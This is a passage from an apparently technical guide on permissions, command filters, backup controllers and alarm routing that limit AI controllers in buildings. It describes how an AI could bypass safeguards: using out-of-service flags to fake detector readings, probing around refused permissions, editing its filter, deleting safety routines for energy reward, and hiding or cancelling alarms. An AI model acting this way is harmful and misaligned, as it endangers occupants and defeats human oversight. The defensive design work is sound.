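Local controllers don't have to check whether the owner has cancelled a token, so an AI controller's token should expire soon, perhaps after a day. When a local controller refuses a command, its error message names the missing permission, and some devices then request that permission automatically. The owner has to configure the authorisation server to refuse these requests from the AI controller. The standard requires the server to notify a person or a management system when it refuses. Repeated refusals could show that an agent is looking for a way around a restriction, as Claude did on the websites in Anthropic's October report.

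### Settings an AI account should never change

The override permission covers the out-of-service flag, which technicians use for testing. Setting the flag on a sensor's BACnet point disconnects the point from the real sensor and lets a program write any reading. An AI controller could do this to the boiler room's carbon monoxide detector and write zero. It could also hide a broken sensor, because the flag makes the value that reports faults writable too. ASHRAE (2024) clarified in a separate addendum how devices should respond when someone writes that value.

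On an output, the out-of-service flag can bypass the priority array. An AI controller can take a running fan's point out of service with a single message. Smoke control can still write "off" at level 2, and the operator's screen will show the fan as off, but the point no longer controls the relay, so the fan may keep running. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance quoted earlier, lists safety-process bypasses among the significant risks of AI in such systems.

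An AI account should have no write access to limits such as the 5 °C threshold for frost protection, the lowest permitted heating setpoint and the default that applies when all 16 slots are empty. If an AI controller has changed the default for a heating output to "off", withdrawing its commands will not turn the heating back on.

An AI controller that is rewarded for saving energy may well delete safety routines that look wasteful. For example, the hot-water system may run extra hot at three in the morning once a week to kill *Legionella*, and a staircase fan may run for ten minutes a month as a test, with nobody on the stairs.

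Software interlocks are part of the controller program, so a new program can omit one with no visible effect under ordinary conditions, as the contractor's program did in the building where the coil froze.

### A permission design for the example building

The AI controller in the example building should have its own device number, certificate and priority level, and should never use a person's login. If a second AI agent sorts alarms, it needs its own read-only account. Whether it may also silence alarms should be decided separately.

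The owner then lists the points that the AI controller may change. Anything missing from the list is off limits. The figures here are illustrative:

| Point | Permitted range | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|
| Office supply-air setpoint | 14 to 26 °C | 4 °C in five minutes |
| Office fan speed in working hours | 40 to 100% | 10 percentage points in five minutes |
| Heating setpoint in each flat | 18 to 23 °C | 1 °C in 15 minutes |
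| Hot-water tank setpoint | Read only | None |
| Basement extractor fan | Read only | None |
| Smoke, carbon monoxide and refrigerant detectors | Read only | None |

The 18 °C minimum follows the WHO guideline. The limit on how fast the office setpoint can change would spread the morning's jump from 16 to 24 °C over ten minutes, which is slow enough for someone to notice a mistake but fast enough to warm the offices before people arrive.

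VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver* documentation describes a working version of part of this design. Programs can write only to points that a configuration file marks as writable, and the driver returns an error if a command's priority is too high. By default, the highest priority it allows is level 8, so an AI controller could still overwrite the caretaker's commands. The sample configuration makes level 10 the highest, which is safer. The sample list of points also gives ranges, such as 0 to 100% for a valve, but the driver ignores that column, so entering 18 to 23 °C there would not stop a program from writing a value outside that range.

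A list like this restricts only commands sent through the driver. The AI controller's computer must therefore have a network connection only to the driver, and the AI controller must not be able to edit the configuration file. It is safest to set the ranges in the local controllers, where they apply to every sender.

### One-way signals, keys and hand switches

An AI controller can make better choices if it receives a signal that a detector has found smoke, but it doesn't need to send anything back. The fire panel can send this signal by closing a relay contact, which the building automation system reads, and no command can travel the other way. A read-only network account can give the AI controller more detail, such as which room the smoke is in, but it relies on software to block anything other than reads.

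Some buildings run fire alarms and other systems over a shared circuit. NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, has provisions for barrier gateways on such circuits, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems*. The gateways must be "listed", meaning a testing organisation has approved them for the purpose. In *Fire Alarm Systems With Building Automation and Control Systems*, Bushby sees benefits in connecting fire alarms to building automation and considers BACnet suitable for it, but cautions that communication standards alone can't preserve the integrity of a fire alarm.

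Changing a controller's program should require a person in the plant room. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks new programs until someone turns it. If a controller has no such switch, the installer may be able to turn off network uploads and leave only the socket on the device. But every update, including security fixes, then needs a site visit. Staff also have to turn the key switch back and take the key out afterwards, because the controller can still be reprogrammed while the switch is in the programming position.

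Firefighters' commands need to take priority over everyone else's. In buildings with smoke-control systems, firefighters have a panel that controls the fans and dampers directly. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, commands from this panel have the highest priority of any control point in the building. If other controls can also operate a fan, the panel has an on-auto-off setting for it, and those controls work only when the fan is set to auto. The panel must also be able to override freezestats, duct smoke detectors and high-temperature cut-outs. A firefighter may need to keep a fan running to protect the stairs even if a coil freezes.

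The Massachusetts code allows complex systems to use an approved computer interface instead. An owner should then ask how the commands reach the fans. If a firefighter's "off" is only an entry in slot 1, any device that can write Null to that slot can delete it. Writing Null does not cancel an "off" from a switch wired into each fan's control circuit.

A hand-off-auto switch beside a fan lets a caretaker run the fan, stop it or leave it to the controller. If the installer wires the switch into the fan's control circuit, the off position breaks the circuit, so no network command can start the fan while a technician is working on it. In some cabinets, the local controller only reads the switch position and issues a matching command at priority level 7, which a higher-priority command can override. The hand position can bypass software interlocks, so hardwired safeguards such as the freezestat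 should stay in the circuit in every switch position, except where a firefighter's panel has to override them. A manual on ManualsLib requires the firefighters' station to override the hand-off-auto switches too.

### Homes

Home systems rarely give each program its own account. An assistant normally acts with the permissions of the person who set it up, and the latest command usually overrides earlier ones.

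Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, has an interface for language models called Assist. The household chooses which devices to expose, and the model can request only certain kinds of action on them. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) wanted agents that could repair a smart home as well as operate it. They did not use Assist because it was too limited and excluded all administrative tasks. Instead, they used Home Assistant's REST interface, a broader set of web commands that also covers automations and connections to outside services.

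They then added restrictions of their own. They wrote the agent's tools by hand, blocked access to the operating system and network settings, and issued a temporary token that a user could cancel from the dashboard. When they asked for information from a blocked area, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. This suggests the restriction works, though a few attempts can't rule out every way around it.

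The token was still meant to simulate a privileged user's access, and the agent could write working automations. The strongest protection was that the researchers connected no critical devices, only dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light. This was sensible for an experiment, but a household that wants an AI controller to manage its heating has to connect the heating system.

The results also don't strongly support the broader access. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 25 failures in categories such as power cuts, lost connections and threats to life. No combination of model and method scored above 48.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary commands. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Even so, a household can allow an agent to read error logs and suggest repairs without letting it carry them out.

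The best-known checks on the large commercial platforms protect doors. Amazon's Alexa asks for a spoken PIN before it unlocks one, and Apple's Siri generally needs an unlocked phone. Google lets device makers require a confirmation or a PIN before a command takes effect. These checks are meant to stop burglars, and changing a thermostat setpoint doesn't usually trigger them. In tests by Nassi and colleagues, planted text made Google's assistant switch on a boiler and open the windows.

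Matter, a device standard that all three companies support, has permissions more like BACnet's. Its main levels are view, operate, manage and administer. On a thermostat, a program with the operate permission can change the setpoint, but it needs the manage permission to change the lowest allowed setpoint or add a correction to the temperature sensor. This is the right division for an AI controller, but the platform that first connects a device to the home receives the administer permission, so only the platform's own rules restrict an assistant built into it. A household can test those rules by setting a minimum temperature on the thermostat and asking the assistant to go below it, then asking it to lower the minimum. If either request works, the home needs a separate low-temperature thermostat that the assistant can't reach.

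## Checking each AI command before equipment acts on it

A command filter is fixed software that checks whether each AI command is safe, then passes, alters or replaces it before the equipment acts. A list of permitted settings can't establish whether a particular command is safe, because safety also depends on conditions. An hour without heat, for example, is harmless in May but dangerous in January. Some filters only check that the commanded value is within a range. Others predict what the command will do to the room, or keep a second controller ready to take over.

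### Ranges and rates of change

The 18 to 23 °C range for the flats in the example building works as a filter if the local controller applies it. The calculation takes one line:

setpoint = min(23, max(18, request))

If the AI controller requests 12 °C for a flat with a minimum setting of 18 °C, the check raises the command to 18 °C. A rate-of-change limit similarly caps the difference between consecutive commands.

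The best field evidence for a fixed range comes from the Indiana house, where a simple software layer enforced the 17 °C minimum setpoint. The layer applied to both the learned controller and a second controller that planned with a fixed model and ran for about a month in an earlier winter. Mulayim and colleagues write that this layer "ensured that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures".

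A limit on setpoints can't ensure that, because the room reaches its setpoint only if the heat pump works, has enough power and gets a correct temperature reading. In that house, the thermostat used its own sensor, in a different place from the one the controllers used, and often stopped the heating early. The 17 °C lower limit was also a degree below the WHO minimum. The house averaged 18.3 °C under the learning controller, 19.1 °C under the planning one and 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat. Mulayim and colleagues didn't run a month without the layer and don't report how often it changed a command. The trial therefore shows that a fixed range is practical in an occupied home, but not how much harm it prevented.

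### Logical rules

A range applies to one setting at a time, so it can't stop a dangerous combination such as the basement extractor fan and the burner running together without enough inlet air. A logical rule can. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, wrote ten rules for a simulated one-room home with seven devices. The first is:

always: (air conditioner on → heater not on) and (heater on → air conditioner not on)

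The arrow means "if this, then that". A filter can enforce this rule just by blocking commands. If the heater is running and the AI controller sends a command to turn on the air conditioner, the filter blocks it.

The second rule is more demanding:

always: (someone is home or asleep) and (temperature below 16 °C) → heater on

Here the filter has to switch the heater on itself, as well as refuse commands, because an AI controller can break the rule by sending nothing. Even then, the room may stay cold if the heater is broken or too small.

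Li and colleagues used their rules to find faults, not to filter commands. They simulated the home with outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023 and checked the rules every minute. Three small language models stood in for the residents and chose device settings every half hour. Without the models, the simulation violated only four of the ten rules, including the second. With them, violations of every rule became more common. The models are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

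The rules also contain mistakes that would matter in a filter. One rule's description requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, but its formula requires it when the air is too dry. Another rule's description turns the heater off when the room is hot and nobody is home. Its formula uses "or" instead of "and", which would turn the heater off in every empty house and could let the pipes freeze in winter. That formula can also contradict the second rule. If the home is in sleep mode but a separate presence sensor misses the sleeper, the second rule requires the heater to be on while the formula requires it to be off.

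A designer can find contradictions between the rules in advance. Seven on-off devices, three occupancy modes and three temperature ranges make 1,152 cases, and a short program can check them all. An engineer still has to decide which rule takes priority and compare each formula with the written rule it is meant to express.

### Predicting the next hour

The second rule turns the heater on only after the room falls below 16 °C. A predictive filter can act earlier because it calculates what a command would do before passing it on.

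The designer first chooses a safe set, which contains every state of the building in which the hazard is absent. In this example, it is every room temperature of 17 °C or more, the same minimum as in the Indiana house. The safe set also has to be invariant under control, which means that from every state inside it, some available command keeps the next state inside for any weather within stated bounds. Otherwise the building can reach a state where no possible command passes the filter.

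The filter then makes the smallest change to the AI's command that keeps the next state safe:

choose u to minimise |u − u(AI)|, such that next state(x, u) is in the safe set

Here x is the current state and u is the heating power. If the AI's command keeps the room at 17 °C or above, the smallest change is zero, so the command passes unchanged.

Take the small house used earlier to show how fast a building cools, with R = 5 °C per kilowatt and C = 2 kilowatt-hours per °C. The room is at 18 °C, the air outside is at −10 °C, and the AI controller commands no heat for the next hour. The cooling equation from Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also has a term for heating power, Q. If Q stays constant, the room drifts towards T(outside) + RQ instead of the outdoor temperature. Over one hour, a tenth of the house's time constant, its distance from that temperature shrinks by the factor e^(−0.1)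 = 0.9048. So:

T(next) = T(outside) + RQ + (T − T(outside) − RQ) × 0.9048

Collecting the terms in Q separates the cooling from the heating:

T(next) = [−10 + 28 × 0.9048] + 5 × (1 − 0.9048) × Q = 15.33 + 0.476 × Q

With no heat, the room would fall to about 15.3 °C. To keep it at 17 °C, the filter needs:

Q = (17 − 15.33) / 0.476 ≈ 3.5 kW

The filter therefore replaces the AI's 0 kW command with 3.5 kW. If the AI had commanded 4 kW, the room would have ended the hour at 17.2 °C and the filter would have passed the command through unchanged.

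An hour later the room is at 17 °C, and staying there takes 27 ÷ 5 = 5.4 kW. If the AI controller keeps commanding no heat, the filter sets the heating to 5.4 kW every hour and the room stays at 17 °C all night. An optimiser rewarded for saving energy could well settle into this pattern. People would then be living at the floor temperature, so the floor should be a temperature they can tolerate all winter, at least 18 °C in a home.

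### Bad sensors, wrong models and weak heaters

Now suppose the room is still at 18 °C but the sensor reads 3 °C too high. The filter starts its calculation from 21 °C:

T(next) = −10 + 31 × 0.9048 ≈ 18.0 °C

That is above the floor, so the filter passes the command for no heat, and the real room falls to 15.3 °C. In the second hour the sensor reads 18.3 °C and the filter supplies about 2.9 kW, but the real room still falls to 14.3 °C. It stays there, with the sensor showing 17.3 °C. The room is nearly 3 °C below the floor even though the filter's calculations are correct at every step.

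The filter could check for the fault by comparing each prediction with the next reading, but in this case they differ by only 0.3 °C an hour. Mulayim and colleagues reported errors of 0.41 and 0.64 °C for the two models they fitted to the Indiana house, so this difference would look like ordinary noise. Averaging over several days might reveal the fault, but a low-temperature thermostat with its own sensor would protect the resident on the first night.

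The filter can also fail with a perfect sensor if its model of the house is wrong. If someone leaves a window ajar and R falls from 5 to 4, the same 3.5 kW leaves the room at 16.4 °C. Designers can allow for this by aiming above the floor. With a margin of 0.64 °C, the filter supplies 4.8 kW, which brings the draughty room back to almost exactly 17 °C. But 0.64 °C was an average error in one house, so the error will be larger in some hours.

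Sometimes no command can make the room warm enough. An 8 kW heating system can make the room at most 3.8 °C warmer after an hour than it would be with no heat. At −10 °C outside, a room that has fallen below 15.6 °C can't get back to 17 °C within the hour. In steady weather, 8 kW holds the house 40 °C above the outdoor temperature, so when it is below −23 °C outside, the set of temperatures above 17 °C is no longer invariant. The designer has to decide beforehand what the filter does when it finds no permitted command. Turning on full heat and sending a message to a person is a reasonable choice. Passing on the AI's command unchanged is a bad choice, but carelessly written software may do it.

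### A backup controller that takes over in time

A filter that looks one hour ahead can miss problems that take longer to develop. If the forecast is −28 °C for the next six hours, the house drifts towards 12 °C even with the heating at full power. A room that starts at 18 °C falls below 17 °C, the minimum allowed, after about 1.8 hours and reaches 15.3 °C after six. It would have to start at 21.1 °C to stay above the minimum for all six hours.

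*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. With that forecast, a room at 18 °C is admissible but not recoverable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle that needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. At 10 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres. If a wall is 8 metres ahead, the vehicle hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

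*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex design: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. In a house, these could be the AI controller, an ordinary thermostat program set to 19 °C, and a few lines of fixed code. The monitor has to switch to the thermostat program while that program can still keep the room safe.

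A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move between two checks. When it is −10 °C outside, a room near 20 °C can lose 3 °C an hour. If the region's lower limit is 17 °C, a monitor that checks every 15 minutes needs a margin of 0.75 °C, so it takes over at 17.75 °C. A monitor that checks hourly needs a margin of 3 °C and has to take over at 20 °C, which leaves the AI controller almost no temperature range to work in. More frequent checks therefore allow the AI more freedom at the same level of protection.

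*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this switch with filters that intervene gradually. The smallest-change filter in the previous example is gradual and discards less of the AI's work, but it needs a good model of the house at every step. The Simplex thermostat needs no model once it is in charge, and a technician can test it with the AI switched off. In most homes, these advantages matter more than the extra energy the filter would save. The second thermostat described earlier, wired in parallel with the AI-controlled one, does much the same job without a monitor program.

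Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, so the monitor should hand control back at a higher temperature than the one at which it took over, say 19 °C. They tested their design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, where the backup controller prevented failures by the learned one. A house responds much more slowly than either, which makes switching easier, but its weather and occupants are harder to model mathematically.

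### From Google's data centres to other buildings

Large cooling plants have had filters of this kind for years. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, announced a system that at first only recommended actions, which people carried out. By 2018, Gamble and Gao reported that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. The AI ran in the cloud and chose only actions that it predicted would meet its safety constraints. According to the news site CFOtech, the local control system in the data centre verified each action before carrying it out.

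In 2022, Luo and colleagues reported two trials that extended this work to ordinary commercial buildings. Before each command, the software evaluated about 100,000 combinations of settings, predicting the energy use and 24 other quantities that had limits for each one. It discarded combinations predicted to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the software added a safety margin when their results differed.

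The filter that checked commands was part of the AI controller and used the same learned model that chose them, so one error could make both the command and the check wrong. The building's own control system checked commands separately.

The trials also ran into most of the problems in the worked example. The 59 constraints on the settings sometimes left no permitted combination, so the engineers had to work out with the facility manager which ones were necessary. Some limits on measurements were so tight that the ordinary control program broke them too. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors.

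The most instructive problem was that a model trained on the old control program's records often learned to ignore the commands and predict from the state of the plant alone, because the program had rarely varied its commands. The model's predictions still looked accurate, but a filter built on it would be useless because it would predict the same temperature with the heating on or off. Mulayim and colleagues found something similar in Indiana when they simulated an hour at full power. Some versions of their model had smaller errors but badly underestimated the effect of the heating. Anyone who installs a predictive filter should run the same test. In the example house, an hour at 8 kW should make the predicted temperature 3.8 °C higher than an hour with no heat.

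Sources disagree about whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it does, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says this claim needs a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one, which supports the first view. The 2024 review also describes a later system, from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, that controls temperatures at sites where about 40% of the energy goes on cooling equipment.

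More recent work supports checking commands instead of relying on penalties during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that learned to imitate an existing one and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. This reduced temperature violations far more than adjusting the reward did, and still saved substantial power. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) calls for explicit safety and plausibility checks, partly because operators would be reluctant to trust an optimiser they can't inspect.

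### What recent guarantees cover

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that "guarantees full compliance" with requests from the electricity grid. The grid operator might ask a building to use 30% less energy than usual between six in the evening and four in the morning. The filter divides the energy still allowed by the time remaining and keeps the heating valve near that average. It allows larger departures when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and becomes stricter towards the end of the period.

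Jüni and colleagues tested this in a month-long simulation of a bedroom in a Swiss research building. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour:

| Controller | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 97.12 | 40.75 |
| AI, no grid requests | 75.62 | 21.41 |
| AI with grid requests, no filter | 100.56 | 18.07 |
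| AI with grid requests and filter | 103.56 | 19.42 |

The filter made comfort about 3% worse, and the filtered AI did worse on comfort than the ordinary rules. Jüni and colleagues say their controller beat those rules on comfort, but it did so over three simulated days, not over the month. None of this discomfort was dangerous, because the comfort band was unusually warm, at 23.5 to 25 °C, as the sunny room needed little heating. Still, the safety filter can hold back heat from a cold room, and Jüni and colleagues suggest that such grid requests may be inappropriate in extreme weather.

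Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certified a trained controller in advance instead of checking each command as it runs. Their simulation covers eight zones at a residential test site in Morocco, and their safe set requires every zone to stay between 20 and 26 °C. This is a comfort range, so a room at 19.5 °C would count as unsafe even though most people would find it only slightly cool.

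The certificate relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when an input changes by one unit. The simulation records many states and the temperatures ten minutes after each. Any other state should lie close to a recorded one, so the temperatures that follow it should also be close to the recorded ones. Ziadi and colleagues calculated that they would differ by at most 0.997 °C. If every recorded temperature lies between about 21 and 25 °C, no nearby state can lead to temperatures outside the 20 to 26 °C band. The reported margin of 2.003 °C is half the width of the band (3 °C) minus 0.997 °C, so it doesn't mean that the rooms stay two degrees away from the limits.

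This argument falls short of a guarantee. Ziadi and colleagues cite as evidence that the rooms stayed between 20 and 26 °C all year, but their theorem needs the narrower range. They also estimated the limits on the building's behaviour from recorded data, so the building could change faster in conditions the data doesn't cover. One estimate is clearly too cautious, since it would let a one-degree difference between rooms grow to 34.6 degrees in ten minutes, but nothing shows that the others are cautious too.

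The headline results come from an earlier version of the controller, not the certified one. The earlier version left the band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for ordinary rules, and used 2.4% less energy. Ziadi and colleagues then retrained it with 99% of the weight on comfort to obtain the certificate, so a buyer can't assume that the certified version saves as much energy.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make an AI controller perform worse. If the controller trains with the filter in place and keeps the same filter afterwards, it stays safe throughout training and can end up performing as well as the best controller that never breaks the safety limits. This answers a common worry that a controller unaware of its filter will keep issuing commands that the filter overrides,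 and so perform badly.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set and no others. It also assumes that the system starts in a safe state and doesn't change over time. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs per method. A filter that simulated the car's path ahead allowed no violations. One that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

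The first filter worked because a stopped car is safe, so it only had to check that the car could still stop. A heating system has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off lets the room cool. Buildings also change as air filters clog, sensors drift and tenants replace windows. The proof is therefore a good reason to train a building's AI controller with its filter in place, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is correct.

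### Why the filter needs its own computer

A filter on the AI controller's own computer is easy to install and will catch many ordinary mistakes, but it isn't an independent safeguard. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the backup controller, the protection is lost. A language-model agent that can edit files on that computer could also change the filter's limits, and so could an attacker who hijacks the agent.

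Nesti and colleagues deal with this by running the neural-network controller and the monitor in separate compartments of one chip, with a small supervising program between them. They treat the large operating system and many outside software libraries in the neural network's compartment as untrustworthy. The monitor can also switch to the backup if the neural network answers too late. *S3A* (2012) goes further and moves the monitor and backup controller to a separate processor. It cites Stuxnet, malicious software that reprogrammed an industrial controller, as evidence that attackers can also corrupt trusted controllers.

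Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip because vehicles have little space, weight or power to spare. A plant room doesn't have these limits and usually already contains a separate local controller. The filter should run on that controller, with permissions that stop the AI controller from reprogramming the filter. The hardwired devices must stay because the filter will still share a temperature sensor and a relay with ordinary control, so one fault can disable both.

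The AI controller must not be able to change the filter's model of the house either. In Indiana, the learning controller updated its own model every night, and by the end the model implied that sunshine cooled the house. If the filter's model in the worked example were updated the same way and R drifted from 5 to 10, the filter would supply 0.75 kW instead of 3.5 kW, and the room would fall to 15.7 °C while the filter predicted 17 °C.

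The filter should also confirm that its command arrived by reading the setpoint back from the thermostat, as Mulayim and colleagues recommend. If the setpoint doesn't match the command, the local controller should return to its own schedule, and someone should investigate the mismatch.

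## Keeping alarms out of the AI controller's power

When a command filter finds no safe command for a freezing flat, it can turn on full heat and send a message to a person. If the heat pump has broken down, only the message can help the resident, and an AI agent that sorts the building's messages might hide it.

### The six steps of an alarm

If a bin catches fire in an office in the example building, a ceiling detector measures the smoke (detecting) and the fire panel compares the reading with a threshold (deciding). The panel then switches on the sounders (sounding) and signals the caretaker and an alarm receiving centre, a staffed office that calls the fire service (notifying). After firefighters check the building, someone turns off the sounders (silencing) and returns the panel to normal (resetting).

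A reasonable policy lets the AI controller read every step and add to most of them, but never delay or stop a warning:

| Step | The AI controller may | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Read the sensor, use extra sensors of its own | Lower the sensitivity, take a detector out of service |
| Deciding | Read the result, report a fire the detectors missed | Raise the threshold, add a delay |
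| Sounding | Start the sounders after a person has had a short time to check | Hold back or shorten the sound |
| Notifying | Call more people, add the room or a camera picture | Hold back or close a message |
| Silencing | Record who silenced the alarm and when | Silence it |
| Resetting | List the detectors that still sense smoke | Reset the panel |

The installer should send each original alarm signal by a route that bypasses the AI controller and give the controller only a copy. In the boiler room, the carbon monoxide detector's message currently reaches the caretaker's phone only through the building automation system, where an AI agent may close it. A detector with its own sounder and a relay that triggers a separate dialler would fix this. A second relay contact can supply the controller's copy.

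The UK Fire Industry Association's *Guidance on IP connectivity and remote services* (2026) makes a similar division. It allows remote read-only monitoring to help a building's users respond to an alarm, but not to carry the signal to the receiving centre or the signal that starts an evacuation. Speed is another reason to keep an AI out of that path. BS 5839-1:2025, the British code of practice for fire alarms in non-domestic buildings, says that an alarm from a life-protection system should reach the receiving centre within 90 seconds, according to NSI's *Revision of BS 5839-1* (2025). If the link fails completely, the panel and the centre should both show the failure within three minutes. An AI agent that weighed the evidence for two minutes before forwarding an alarm would already have missed the 90-second deadline.

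An AI controller can be useful when an alarm reaches too few people. Under committee text for the 2022 edition of NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, a smoke alarm inside one flat must not set off the whole building's alarm (NFPA, 2020). The building's panel may show it only as a supervisory signal, which ranks below a fire alarm. If a flat's alarm kept sounding for two minutes, an AI controller could phone the resident and then the caretaker.

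### Raise, never cancel

The rule that an AI may raise a life-safety alarm but never cancel one has a simple logical form:

alarm = detector or AI controller

If either the detectors or the AI controller can set off the alarm, the AI can raise an alarm but can't silence one. An installer can build this by wiring a relay on the AI's computer to a spare input on the fire panel, and leaving out any connection that could send commands to the panel's other functions.

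The main objection is that false alarms are dangerous too. People who have evacuated four times because of burnt toast may stay at their desks the fifth time. Suppose the example building has 20 false alarms a year and one real fire in ten years. An AI that cancelled 99% of false alarms and 1% of real ones would stop 198 of the 200 false alarms in that decade, with a 1% chance of silencing the alarm for the fire. If the false alarms would have made even a few per cent of the occupants ignore the alarm for that fire, letting the AI cancel alarms looks safer.

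However, nobody could establish the 1% figure. To be 95% confident that the AI wrongly cancels no more than 1% of real alarms, an owner would need to see it handle about 300 real fires without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years in this building. A laboratory can test a smoke detector by lighting standard fires near it. An AI controller may also respond to tenants' messages, camera pictures and the last forty false alarms, so laboratory fires test far less of what could mislead it. The errors are also not all accidental. In the emergency-alert experiments, some models cancelled a rescue despite clear evidence that it was needed.

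There are also ways to reduce false alarms without cancelling any. BS 5839-1:2025 recommends that users investigate every false alarm, according to FIA's *Guide to the changes in BS 5839-1:2025* (2025), and it sets two thresholds using this rate:

false alarm rate = 100 × (false alarms in a year) / (automatic detectors)

A rate above 4 calls for a preliminary investigation, and a rate above 5 calls for an in-depth one if the system has more than 40 detectors. If the example building had 60 detectors, the third false alarm in a year would bring the rate to 5 and prompt a preliminary investigation, and the fourth would bring it to 6.7 and prompt an in-depth one. At 20 false alarms a year, the rate would be 33, so the building in the objection has a detector problem that someone should have fixed long ago.

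An AI controller with read-only access can help find the cause of false alarms. It might find that most come from one detector outside a shower room at 7:30 a.m., so a technician could move or replace it. BS 5839-1:2025 also recommends multi-sensor detectors, which combine measurements such as smoke and heat, in places where ordinary smoke detectors are more likely to give false alarms. Hammerberg (2025), in *The Winds of Code Change*, expects such detectors to become standard in the US as well. Honeywell has announced one that distinguishes fire from steam, dust and mist, according to Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026). A detector like this also filters out some signals, but a laboratory can test it with real smoke, and an AI agent elsewhere in the building can't persuade it not to raise an alarm.

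Some fire panels have a feature called alarm verification, which waits to see whether a detector still senses smoke before sounding the alarm. The 2025 edition of NFPA 72 allows this only where nuisance alarms have occurred or are likely, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat*. Installers must record the feature's use and protect it with a password or limited access, and an AI controller should not have that password.

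NFPA 72 also lets people briefly delay an alarm. In a "positive alarm sequence", trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge a detector's signal at the fire panel, then up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. The full alarm sounds if they miss either deadline or if a second detector responds, so the delay is at most three and a quarter minutes. An AI controller could show staff a camera picture or readings from nearby detectors during the delay, but a person should acknowledge the signal and reset the system.

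The same sequence would suit alarms that the AI controller raises itself. If it detects signs of an overheating battery on a thermal camera, for example, the caretaker would get three minutes to look, and the sounders would start if nobody responded. The owner should count the AI's false alarms with all the others. If it causes two in a year, say, the owner could disconnect it from the sounders but still let it phone the caretaker.

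### Silencing and resetting a building's fire alarm

Current fire-alarm standards already come close to this rule, although they were written for human technicians. NFPA's text for the 2022 edition allows remote silencing and resetting only for testing and maintenance, and only on parts of the system that staff have taken out of service. A qualified person on site must enable these functions with a password or other limited access. People at either end must be able to cut the connection at any time, and it must close automatically after an hour of inactivity. Remote diagnostics have fewer conditions because they only query the system.

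The published 2022 edition of NFPA 72 requires a qualified person on site for a reset or a program change, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NFPA 72 Changes*. The 2025 edition still requires a technician in the building while another installs software updates remotely, TheBigRedGuide reports. Many places have not yet adopted the 2025 edition, so an owner should check which edition applies locally.

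Under the FIA's guidance in Britain, someone must check the site in person before anyone silences or resets an alarm remotely. A remote operator may disable a detector only after consulting the person responsible for the building, and the fire panel must show that the detector is disabled. The operator must also tell the building's users and the receiving centre when the work starts and ends, and a competent person then checks the system on site.

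This guidance builds on clause 43.4 of BS 5839-1:2025, a new clause that covers remote services and cybersecurity. According to FIA's guide to the changes, the clause recommends authenticating each request for a remote connection and assessing the risk before any remote work. BS 5839-1 is a code of practice, so its recommendations aren't legally binding by themselves, but alarm companies have to follow them to keep their approval from NSI, a British inspection body.

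Clause 43.4 refers to EN 50710, a 2021 European standard. According to iTeh Standards' *Requirements for the provision of secure remote services for fire safety systems* (2021), the standard has separate requirements for reading data, controlling a system and writing new settings. Its introduction warns that remote work without strict procedures could accidentally deactivate part of a system. The standard also covers smoke control, emergency loudspeakers and any management system connected to them, so it would apply to much of what an AI controller might use in a large building.

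These rules still apply if the AI runs on a computer on site. EN 50710 covers work through a remote connection whether the operator is on or off the site, and NFPA's committee noted that a "remote" device such as a tablet may be inside the building. EN 50710 doesn't exclude machines either; as quoted by FIA, it requires the authorisation to identify the "person / automation system" doing the work. The owner's contract with the service company should cover automated sessions, and it can require them all to be read-only.

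Requiring a person on site helps only if that person checks properly. If an AI agent asks the caretaker to confirm that there is no fire, and the caretaker taps "yes" from bed, the building doesn't meet the wording or the purpose of the British guidance. Having the only working silence and reset buttons on the fire panel is better, because the caretaker then has to get up and read which detector has responded.

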